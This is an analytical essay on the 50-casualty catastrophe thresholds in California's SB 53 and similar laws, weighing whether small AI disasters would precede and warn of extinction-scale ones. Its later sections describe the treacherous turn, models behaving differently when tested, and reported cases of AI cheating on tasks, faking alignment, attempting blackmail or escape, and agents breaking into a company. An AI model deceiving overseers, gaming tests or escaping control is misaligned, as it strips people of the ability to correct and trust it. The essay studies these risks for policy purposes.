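# Low statutory thresholds as a way to regulate precursors of existential AI catastrophe

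## What AI statutes count as a catastrophe, and the case for a low figure

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI systems. California went first, in September 2025, with SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a risk that an AI model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same wording.

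Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, some 160 million times the 50 casualties at which these laws start to count a harm as catastrophic. There is an argument that even a legislator who worried mainly about extinction should want a low severity threshold (the number of casualties or the sum of money above which a harm counts as catastrophic in law). On this argument, smaller AI disasters would probably come first, and a government that had already learned to deal with them would be better prepared for something far worse. A low threshold would then be a practical tool against existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

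### The definition, piece by piece

The statutory definition is one long sentence with several conditions. The wording here comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws.

California's definition of catastrophic risk begins with "a foreseeable and material risk". A developer that can foresee a disaster of the right kind therefore already has a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. The legislators set no minimum probability and did not define "foreseeable" or "material", so how likely a disaster must be before it counts is open to argument.

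The risk is that the developer's work on the model "will materially contribute" to the harm, even if the model is not the main cause. If a terrorist releases a nerve agent that a chatbot helped him make, the model may have contributed materially even though the terrorist did the killing. The developer's relevant activities include developing, storing, using and deploying a model. A model that no customer has used can therefore pose a catastrophic risk, and so can model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model) on a badly secured server.

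Under California's SB 53, a disaster counts if it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, whether tangible or intangible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, records that a late amendment excluded loss of equity value, so a fall in a company's share price does not count.

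The harm must also arise from a single incident, so a model that contributed to a thousand deaths in a thousand unrelated incidents would not reach the figure.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
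- evading the control of its developer or user.

This last condition narrows the definition a great deal. If doctors followed a model's bad advice about a drug and 200 patients died in a single incident, the death toll would be four times the threshold. It still would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the doctors were in charge and nobody built a weapon or lost control of anything. An attack in which a hacker closely supervises a model through every step also seems to fall outside the definition, but a terrorist who does the same with a pathogen falls inside it, since the weapons clause has no condition about oversight.

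There are also three exclusions. The first covers information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots). The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

People often shorten this threshold to "fifty deaths", which makes it sound higher than it is, because serious injuries count exactly as deaths do. A chemical release that killed nobody and seriously injured 51 people would qualify. The committee's own synopsis has "more than 50 deaths", though the fuller summary a page later includes the injuries. Tom's Hardware still used the shorthand in October 2026, in the headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. OpenAI's *Frontier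 Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, has "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of the risks it addresses, so this may be loose drafting and not a deliberate narrowing.

A different mistake makes the bar sound lower. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* list the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct side by side, as if any one of them were enough. If that were right, a model that gave expert help with a weapon would pose a catastrophic risk even if the weapon could hurt only three people. In the statute both have to be present, the conduct and the scale. (Both summaries also have "50 or more" where the statute has "more than 50", which matters less.)

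### Two jobs for one definition

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Most of those extra duties concern planning. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk from models it runs only internally. The company must summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and it must send summaries about internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless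 it specifies another reasonable schedule. The definition determines which risks the plan must cover, but not how the company must manage them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as "very light-touch", since developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but can choose their own standards.

The definition also affects which incidents developers must report. Frontier developers of any size must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the other is a model deceiving the developer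 in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. For the remaining two kinds, a single death or bodily injury is enough, so the figure of 50 doesn't apply.

A low casualty figure has different effects in planning and reporting. In planning, it widens the range of scenarios that a company must consider before anyone is hurt. In reporting, it reduces the number of casualties that must occur before a particular reporting duty begins. Someone could reasonably think 50 is about right for planning and much too high for reporting.

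California legislators expected parts of the law to go out of date. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but it need not review the severity threshold. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the responsible office recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual report, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar clause. Those reports begin in 2028 and 2029.

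### Where 50 stands among other definitions

Other states have copied California's threshold of "more than 50" people dead or seriously injured. New York's original law set the threshold at 100 or more, but legislators later amended it to match California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put the same numbers into a draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

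OpenAI's own policy for dangerous capabilities uses much higher figures than these laws. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, these are 40 times and 200 times the statutory figures. An earlier version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, used the term "catastrophic risk" instead, gave no casualty figure beyond "many individuals", and expressly included existential risk. The policy may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still classified the company's newest model under the Preparedness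 Framework.

Academic thresholds are higher still. In the introduction to their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković left the boundary deliberately vague, but they thought a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would fall short of a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would qualify. Congress's test in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is whether an event could significantly harm or set back human civilization on a global scale, with no numerical threshold.

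| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion, property only |
| Severe harm, OpenAI (2025) | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars, any economic damage |
| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | not 10,000 dead; certainly 10 million | not $10 billion; certainly $10 trillion |
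| Global catastrophic risk, 2022 Act | no number | no number |
| Human extinction | about 8 billion dead | not applicable |

The statutory figure of 50 deaths is far below both extinction and what scholars of global risk have meant by catastrophe. Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the statutory figure, while extinction is only 800 times ten million.

OpenAI gives a reason for its high bar, and it runs directly against the case for a low one. The company wants to ensure that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". If attention is scarce, a plan that has to cover every possible 50-casualty event may leave less of it for the events that could kill millions. (The same footnote adds that OpenAI's safety measures also address many risks below the bar.)

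However, some evidence suggests that the number matters less to a company's planning than one would expect. OpenAI now uses both scales: 50 people and $1 billion in its governance framework for regulators, and thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. The capability levels in the two documents are nearly the same, often word for word. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, the governance framework's middle tier and the Preparedness Framework's "High" level both begin where a model can help a novice create a known threat. The governance framework also has a lower tier and some extra categories of risk, but using a figure at least 40 times lower seems not to have changed the main warning levels for weapons and hacking. OpenAI is only one company, and others may have drawn their levels differently.

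### Precursors, warning shots and near misses

The strategic case for a low figure depends on a claim about what small disasters are. Three easily confused terms help to state that claim.

A precursor is an event that shares part of its causal path with a much worse one, and shows that the worse one has become more likely or was narrowly missed. The amount of harm an event causes does not determine whether it is a precursor. A harmless laboratory event may be much more closely related to a threat to humanity's survival than an AI-assisted theft that costs $2 billion, which may be unrelated to any such threat.

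A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a model copies itself to an outside server, and an engineer finds and deletes the copy before it does anything, the event is a near miss. It is also a precursor of any disaster in which a model gets permanently beyond human control. If the copy had first disabled a hospital's computers and killed 60 people, the event would still be a precursor but no longer a near miss.

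A warning shot is a precursor that people notice and that could change what they do. The precursor is not a warning shot if the engineer never finds the copy, or deletes it and tells nobody.

A casualty threshold can catch the version of this story with 60 deaths, but not the near miss, which has no casualties. To require reports of near misses, legislators need an event-based trigger, a legal duty set off by what a system did, such as escaping its test environment, whether or not anyone came to harm. SB 53's category for deceptive models comes close because it requires no injury, but the deception must still demonstrate a materially increased risk of a 50-casualty or billion-dollar disaster. The bill once went further, but a late amendment on the committee's list narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm".

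### The strategic argument

Put in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Smaller AI disasters will happen before any AI disaster that could end humanity.
2. At least some of these smaller disasters will share causes with the largest one, which makes them precursors and not just accidents.
3. A figure of around 50 casualties brings the smaller disasters, or the risk of them, under the law, and a figure on the scale of extinction would not.
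4. By dealing with them, governments and companies will build working oversight in time for the largest one.

If all four are true, someone who cares only about extinction has good reason to support a low figure.

This four-part version is a reconstruction from sources that mostly argue for something narrower. The clearest partial statement of it is in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, written while the bill was waiting for the governor's signature. The newsletter says governments need to hear about critical safety incidents "to intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes", which is close to the second and fourth premises combined. But this supports reporting incidents, not the figure of 50, and the newsletter's examples (harm from unauthorised access to model weights, or from loss of control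 of an AI agent) belong to the categories in which one injury is enough.

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and allow the government to respond if dangerous capabilities appear, which is a mild form of the fourth premise. The same findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as sources of catastrophic risk. But none of the sixteen findings mentions extinction or gives a reason for choosing a threshold of 50 over 500 or 5,000, so it would be a mistake to treat the strategic argument as the statute's official purpose.

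OpenAI similarly treats a lesser stage as the time to prepare for a greater one in its policy on AI systems that speed up AI research. When a model reaches the "High" level, the company's policy is to have made significant progress on safety and security "at this earlier milestone to avoid later risks". Unlike a small disaster, this milestone is a capability that OpenAI can measure, and a model can reach it without anyone being hurt. The policy also cautions that, for wholly new risks, developers may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized", which is a reason not to rely too heavily on small disasters.

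If the first premise is false, the largest disaster happens without any smaller one to learn from. If the second is false, governments gain experience mainly with the wrong problem. If the third is false, the precursors happen but a casualty count misses them, which is a real possibility because a near miss may harm no one. If the fourth is false, the incidents are reported but lead to little action, or to action that comes too late.

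The premises also differ in how much they matter for the two duties that use the definition, reporting and planning. A duty to report disasters is of no use until one happens, so for reporting, the low figure depends heavily on the first premise. The duty to plan is already in force. A company that has to work out how its model might contribute to 51 serious injuries must hire people and publish its approach, even if no such disaster ever occurs. For planning, the low figure therefore depends mostly on whether preparing for a small disaster helps against a very large one.

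### The plain reason

A much simpler reason to set the figure at 50 is that 50 deaths or serious injuries are bad enough in themselves. Governments regulate aircraft, dams and chemical plants without supposing that a crash or a leak could lead to human extinction. This reason does not depend on any of the four premises. Even if small AI disasters were wholly unlike large ones, the law would be worth having if it prevented enough harm to justify its cost.

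Many people will accept both reasons, and both can support the same statute, but they lead to different ways of choosing the threshold. A legislator guided by the plain reason should ask how much harm justifies the burden of compliance. One guided by the strategic reason should ask how much an event would reveal about worse events to come, and the number of casualties is at best a rough guide to that.

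Neither reason fits SB 53 perfectly. If 50 casualties are bad enough in themselves, it is odd that the 200 patients in the hospital example do not count, though a defender could reply that malpractice and product liability law already deal with them. The strategic argument explains that restriction better, because weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised attacks and loss of control are the ways a small AI disaster could plausibly have been much larger. But it explains the casualty count less well, because someone looking for early signs of an existential catastrophe would want to hear about a model that escaped even if it hurt nobody.

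## Whether smaller AI disasters would come before an extinction-scale one

In most kinds of disaster, small events far outnumber large ones. Many more terrorist attacks kill 50 people than kill 3,000, and wars and earthquakes show the same pattern. If AI disasters are similar, the first premise of the strategic argument is very likely true, and governments would have many smaller disasters to learn from before one that could end humanity. But there are reasons to think the worst AI disaster might not fit this pattern.

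### How many smaller disasters to expect

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme events are rare, but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Human height roughly follows a bell curve. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Clauset, Young and Gleditsch calculated that if height were heavy-tailed with about the same average, some 10,000 Americans would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Casualties in wars and terrorist attacks do follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

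The simplest heavy-tailed curve is a power law, on which the number of events that kill at least S people falls in proportion to S^(-a). The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as the death toll rises. If a is 1, events at least ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. If a is 0.5, they are about three times as rare, and if a is 0.25, they are less than twice as rare.

Suppose that AI disasters followed such a curve all the way up to the death of all 8 billion people. For each event of that size, we should then expect (8 billion / 50)^a events that kill at least 50. The same sum works for any other threshold:

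| Exponent a | Events with at least 50 deaths, per extinction | Events with at least 10,000 deaths, per extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 million | 800,000 |
| 0.5 | about 12,600 | about 890 |
| 0.25 | about 112 | about 30 |

If the disasters are independent of each other, the chance that the first one to cross the threshold causes extinction is one divided by the number in the table. With a threshold of 50, that chance is 1 in 12,600 for an exponent of 0.5 and 1 in 112 for an exponent of 0.25. If the threshold is set at extinction itself, the first disaster to cross it always causes extinction.

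Lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 50 multiplies the number of events the law covers by 200^a, which is 200, about 14 or nearly 4 for exponents of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The proportional increase is smallest when the tail is heaviest, which is also when extinction is most likely to come early, but it is still worthwhile. Suppose a government needs to deal with ten disasters before it can handle them well. With an exponent of 0.25, lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 50 reduces the chance that extinction is among the first ten events covered by the law from about 29% to about 9%.

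On the other hand, most of the improvement comes from setting the threshold well below extinction, and much less from lowering it all the way to 50. Reading OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths as 2,000 would give about 45 events per extinction even at 0.25. Someone relying on this calculation alone could be fairly comfortable with a threshold well above the one in SB 53.

### Curves from terrorism and war

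Clauset and Woodard (2013) ran the best-known test of whether small attacks can be used to predict large ones, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*. They took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and removed the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, which they counted as 2,749 deaths. The deadliest remaining attack killed about 500 people. They asked whether a statistician who saw only the remaining attacks should have been surprised by one more than five times as deadly as any of them.

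Clauset and Woodard drew thousands of random samples from the data. For each sample, they fitted a curve to the attacks that killed at least ten people and calculated the chance that at least one attack would be as large as the one they had removed. A power law gave about 30%, or 35% when they also let the starting point of the tail vary. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19% and 11%. The attack was not an extreme outlier under any of these estimates, and they concluded that the processes behind large attacks may not be fundamentally different from those behind small ones.

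Their power law has an exponent of 2.4 for attacks of exactly a given size. A threshold covers all attacks of at least a given size, and for those the exponent is one lower, so a is 1.4. That implies about 270 attacks with 50 or more deaths for each one as large as the attack on New York. The first premise therefore looks very sound for terrorism.

Extrapolating to extinction goes much further beyond the data. The curve was fitted to attacks with between ten and a few thousand deaths, a range that spans a factor of a few hundred, and 8 billion deaths is about 3 million times the top of that range. Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which of their three curves was right. The curves roughly agree about an attack with 2,749 deaths but diverge more and more beyond it. The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that the conditions producing them don't change, which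 Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe in any strong sense. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) also cautions against predicting rare events from past history alone.

Some of these errors would not undermine the first premise, though. If the true curve falls faster than a power law, there would be even more small disasters for each extinction. The premise could be false if the tail is much heavier than the data suggest, or if an extinction results from a process the curve does not describe.

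In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated a power-law curve of death tolls to extinction, using a model they called "naive". For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, they used an exponent of 0.5, so the share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(-0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gave an annual extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, with an exponent of 0.41, gave about 0.5 in a million.

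Their model implies about 10,000 attacks that kill at least 50 people for every attack that kills 5 billion, and about 100,000 for every extinction. But the exponent is very uncertain. It matches the one that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found for chemical and biological attacks, which they estimated from only 19 attacks. They counted injuries together with deaths, and they noted that the casualty figure for the largest attack, the release of sarin in Tokyo, was too high. Their standard error was 0.2, so the exponent could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.7. In the calculation for 8 billion deaths, an exponent of 0.3 gives about 290 events over the threshold of 50, and 0.7 gives about 550,000.

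Millett and Snyder-Beattie also report an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%, more than a hundred times the power-law estimate for terrorism over the same period. The participants may have been much too pessimistic, and nobody had checked how good they were at such estimates. Or they may have expected most of the danger to come from technology that is missing from the historical record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their own historical models conservative because the models leave out such technology. New technology might make small attacks more common too, so the survey doesn't prove that the warning signs would be absent.

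### Why nobody has such a curve for AI

Fitting a curve to AI disasters would require a list of disasters with casualty counts, and the existing records are a poor substitute. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of about 1,500 AI incidents, many concerning discrimination, misinformation or privacy. The dataset grades severity from 1 to 5. A 4 is worse than a 3, but not by any fixed multiple, so the grades cannot be used to estimate the curve's exponent.

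Insurers have a similar problem with cyberattacks, since there have been too few catastrophic ones to analyse alone. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) adds many small losses (the "kittens") to the data and asserts that small and catastrophic losses come from the same distribution. This is reasonable to try for insurance, but whether smaller and extinction-scale AI disasters come from the same distribution is the point in dispute.

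There is also some evidence that the curve for AI is changing. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident are rising. In 2022 the notable case was an airline's chatbot that invented a refund policy; by 2026 lawsuits over deaths were increasing. If both trends continue, the exponent will fall, and we should expect fewer small disasters for each large one.

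### Extinction with no smaller disaster first

Let q be the share of extinction risk from AI that would arrive with no smaller disaster before it, or with one too late for anyone to act on its lessons. For this share, a low threshold would not bring any useful precursor under the law before extinction. The duty to plan would still apply, since it does not depend on a disaster having occurred. Only the remaining share, 1 − q, follows the curve.

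*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) presents a similar model formally. When an AI-driven robot replaces an older machine in a warehouse, most of its failures might follow the distribution already known for such machines, while a small share come from a separate, heavy-tailed distribution. Experts guess the share at first and correct it as failures accumulate. This works for a warehouse because it survives its worst failures, but nobody will be able to correct an estimate of q after an extinction.

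If N is the number of events above the threshold for each extinction on the curve, the chance that extinction comes with no useful warning is q + (1 − q)/N. With an exponent of 0.25, the heaviest tail in the table, and a q of 30%, that chance is 32.3% for a threshold of 10,000 and 30.6% for a threshold of 50. Unless q is very small, q affects the result far more than either the exponent or the threshold does.

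The share of extinction risk that would come without a smaller disaster first, q, also limits how much the law could help through lessons from smaller disasters. If those lessons let governments halve the remaining risk, total extinction risk would fall by 45% with q at 10%, but by only 5% with q at 90%.

The most famous reason to think that q is large is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and pursues its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), explains that an agent does better by cooperating while it can't take what it wants by force or resist being shut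 down, but no longer has to cooperate once it can.

An AI like this has no reason to attempt a takeover that kills 60 people and fails, because a failed attempt would expose it. There would then be no disasters of intermediate severity. A terrorist group, by contrast, may well carry out a small attack because it can't manage a larger one.

Bostrom's version does not require the AI to hide a plan from the beginning. He imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do so only by being helpful and pleasant, and it gets steadily better at this. There is no deception to detect until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably.

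Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn includes small disasters. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become less frequent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, which is true until the turn. Smaller AI disasters could therefore come first, but they may come from different and less intelligent systems, and may teach the wrong lesson. The story weakens the second premise, that small disasters share causes with the largest one, more than it weakens the first.

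A sudden jump in capability could also mean that no moderate-sized disasters come first, even if the AI hid nothing. For example, a developer's model might be able to do little damage in March, and its successor might be able to disable a country's defences in April. Heavy tails and sudden jumps can occur together, however. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system close to a critical threshold, where random fluctuations can tip it into a new regime. In some circumstances, the probability of a jump then closely matches the probability of extreme damage. This would help someone who could measure how close the system was to the threshold, but would be much less useful to someone relying on rising casualties as a warning.

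A severity curve also gives the number of disasters but not their timing. At one disaster a year, the 112 in the table would last for more than a century; at two a week, they would be over in about 13 months. The first annual reports under the New York and Illinois laws are due in 2028 and 2029, so a fast sequence could be over before a legislature received its first recommendations. Responding to a disaster can also take up the time that its warning was supposed to provide. During a severe pandemic, for example, governments would have little attention to spare for AI policy, while AI companies might carry on almost as before.

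### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who worry about AI still expect a smaller disaster to come first and serve as a warning. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), people commonly predict that a limited disaster will be AI's "Chernobyl moment", but the paper's model implies that such an event would not by itself slow the race between developers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, is less confident. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Maybe". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book and are MIRI's leading figures, find it hard to predict whether a more alarming event will happen, but they are definite that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". They argue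 that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment. A visible disaster would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker system, and companies could blame a terrorist who misused it, or the system's own stupidity, and carry on.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that damage grows in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, they write, doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. This is close to a claim that there would be no AI disasters of intermediate severity. But MIRI's position is compatible with many disasters in the range that SB 53 covers. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that these would be clear warnings about superintelligence.

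Some disasters might also happen without anyone learning that AI played a part in them. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and an engineered virus might carry no trace of the chatbot that helped to design it. The company that ran the chatbot could search its records, if it had kept them, but a careful terrorist would spread his questions over several accounts and models, or use a model on his own computer. AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies would probably be easier to trace, but hackers already cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, so people may see the next attack as nothing new. In the model, a disaster that nobody connects with AI is equivalent to no disaster, so it adds to q.

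The main reply to the treacherous turn is that AIs will deceive badly before they deceive well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that, for a system with limited resources, learning to have human values is much easier than learning to fake them. Others developed this into the "sordid stumble", the idea that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it can deceive well enough to hide them. A treacherous turn requires the AI to deceive people well on its first serious attempt, and beginners rarely do anything well on the first attempt. On this view, there should be many clumsy failures, some of them harmful, and q should be small.

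A good counter-argument is that an AI can learn to mislead people without ever going through a stage of obvious lying. A company might train a system to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". The training rewards the label, and readers are biased themselves, so the system learns from the start to find stories that seem fair to each reader. Later it may learn to include one blatantly slanted story so that the other twenty look balanced. It gets steadily better at manipulation without ever telling a clumsy lie that would give it away.

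Incidents so far are evidence that capable AI systems do not reliably hide their aims and wait until they can win. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list models that cheated on coding tasks, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried blackmail or escape in laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company, and OpenAI traced the attack to them about a week later.

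Known cases of AI deception are weaker evidence about the next generation of systems than about current ones. We only know about the deceptions that people discovered, and a successful one would not appear in the record. Most of the laboratory cases were also harmless and took place in contrived scenarios, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why the world was mostly unconcerned. If the early failures are all near misses, a casualty threshold will catch none of them.

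### What would raise or lower q

The value of q depends largely on who or what causes the extinction. If the danger is mainly from people who misuse AI, q should be fairly low, because people of very different skill would try, and most would fail or only partly succeed. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie use as data, caused 330 casualties on average, and one of them started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000. If the danger is mainly from an AI that escapes human control, the treacherous turn applies and q could be high. If the risk is divided equally between the two, and q is 10% for misuse and 70% for loss of control, then q is 40% overall. These numbers are illustrative, but it is hard to justify a figure near zero or one without being very sure which danger is greater.

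Evidence that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested should raise q. So should large jumps in ability from one model to the next, and progress in using AI to speed up AI research, because faster research would shorten the time between the first serious disaster and an extinction-scale one. q should fall if each new generation of models keeps failing visibly, particularly if the more capable ones are no better at concealment. Slower development would also lower q by lengthening the period in which systems can do harm but can't overpower humanity.

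Developers can also try to get the warning a smaller disaster would have given by presenting a model with what looks like a real opportunity to escape or seize control and watching what it does. This works only if the model can't tell that it's being tested.

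## Whether small disasters share causes with the largest ones

The second premise of the strategic argument is that smaller AI disasters share causes with an extinction-scale one. Only if this is true can governments learn from smaller disasters how to prevent the largest. If it is, a precaution that prevents some of the small disasters should also make the largest one less likely.

The overlap in causes between small disasters and the largest ones is a matter of degree. Suppose a precaution cuts the number of small disasters by 20%. It might cut the risk of the largest ones by 20%, by 5%, or not at all. Economists call the ratio of two such percentages an elasticity, which here would be 1, 0.25 or 0. Industrial safety experts have argued about this ratio for decades, though not usually under that name, and they have much better data than anyone has on AI.

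### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert William Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published a book on preventing industrial accidents. According to *Accidents just happen*, in the trade magazine ISHN, his theory predicts 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) lists the assumptions that industry took from the triangle, including that injuries of differing severity have the same underlying causes and that reducing minor injuries by 20% will also reduce major ones by 20%, an elasticity of 1.

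Even if the ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 is exactly right, preventing small accidents may not prevent large ones. Like the severity curve for terrorist attacks, the ratio only describes how common events of different sizes are. An office building has many more paper cuts than fires, but preventing paper cuts won't prevent fires because the two have different causes.

Manuele (2017) reports that attempts to find Heinrich's research have failed, so nobody can check his evidence. Manuele also calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents will reduce severe injuries equally. EHS Today's *Reducing Minor Injuries Does Not Translate to Reduction in Serious Injuries* describes an American study by two consulting organisations, which found that the overall rate of recorded injuries had fallen in recent years but serious injuries and deaths had not fallen at the same rate. In *Triangular fallacy*,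 Marriott goes further, arguing that there are "few, if any, causal links" between minor and major accidents. He thinks that work on minor accidents does harm by drawing attention from the most dangerous activities. On his view, the elasticity could even be negative.

The best test of the triangle is more favourable to it. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether each extra incident at a mine in one year raised the odds of a fatal accident there the next year. They first looked at each type of incident alone, then adjusted for the other types and for the hours worked at the mine.

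| Incident at the mine | Odds of a fatal accident next year, per incident | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times higher | 1.37 times higher |
| Injury with days lost or restricted | 1.10 times higher | no clear effect |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 times higher | no clear effect |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 times higher | 1.02 times higher |

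Most of the unadjusted effect seems to reflect mine size, since large mines have more of everything, including deaths. After adjustment, the roughly 147,000 injuries of the two middle kinds had no detectable predictive value, while the 22,140 events that hurt nobody had some.

A likely explanation is how the regulator chose those harmless events. Mines must report unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than half an hour, any of which could easily have killed a miner. The reporting rule is therefore an event-based trigger that selects events by what they might have led to.

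This evidence shouldn't carry too much weight. The effect of each harmless event is only 2%, and its margin of error overlaps with that for injuries with lost days. The results also depend on how one sorts the injuries. When Yorio and Moore totaled each mine's lost or restricted workdays, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal accident the following year as mines with none, after adjustment for hours worked. They also counted a year with one death the same as a year with several, so they were studying ordinary fatal accidents rather than the rare ones that kill dozens of people.

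Evidence that small disasters predict the largest ones is also weaker than evidence that they share a cause someone can fix. If a careless manager causes both the roof falls and the deaths, propping up the roof will help less than replacing the manager.

### Personal safety and process safety

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose chimney was open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the chimney and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), also from the CSB, notes that everyone who died was in or near the trailers that BP had put close to the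 unit for its contractors.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and failing equipment, which can release enough energy or poison to kill many people at once.

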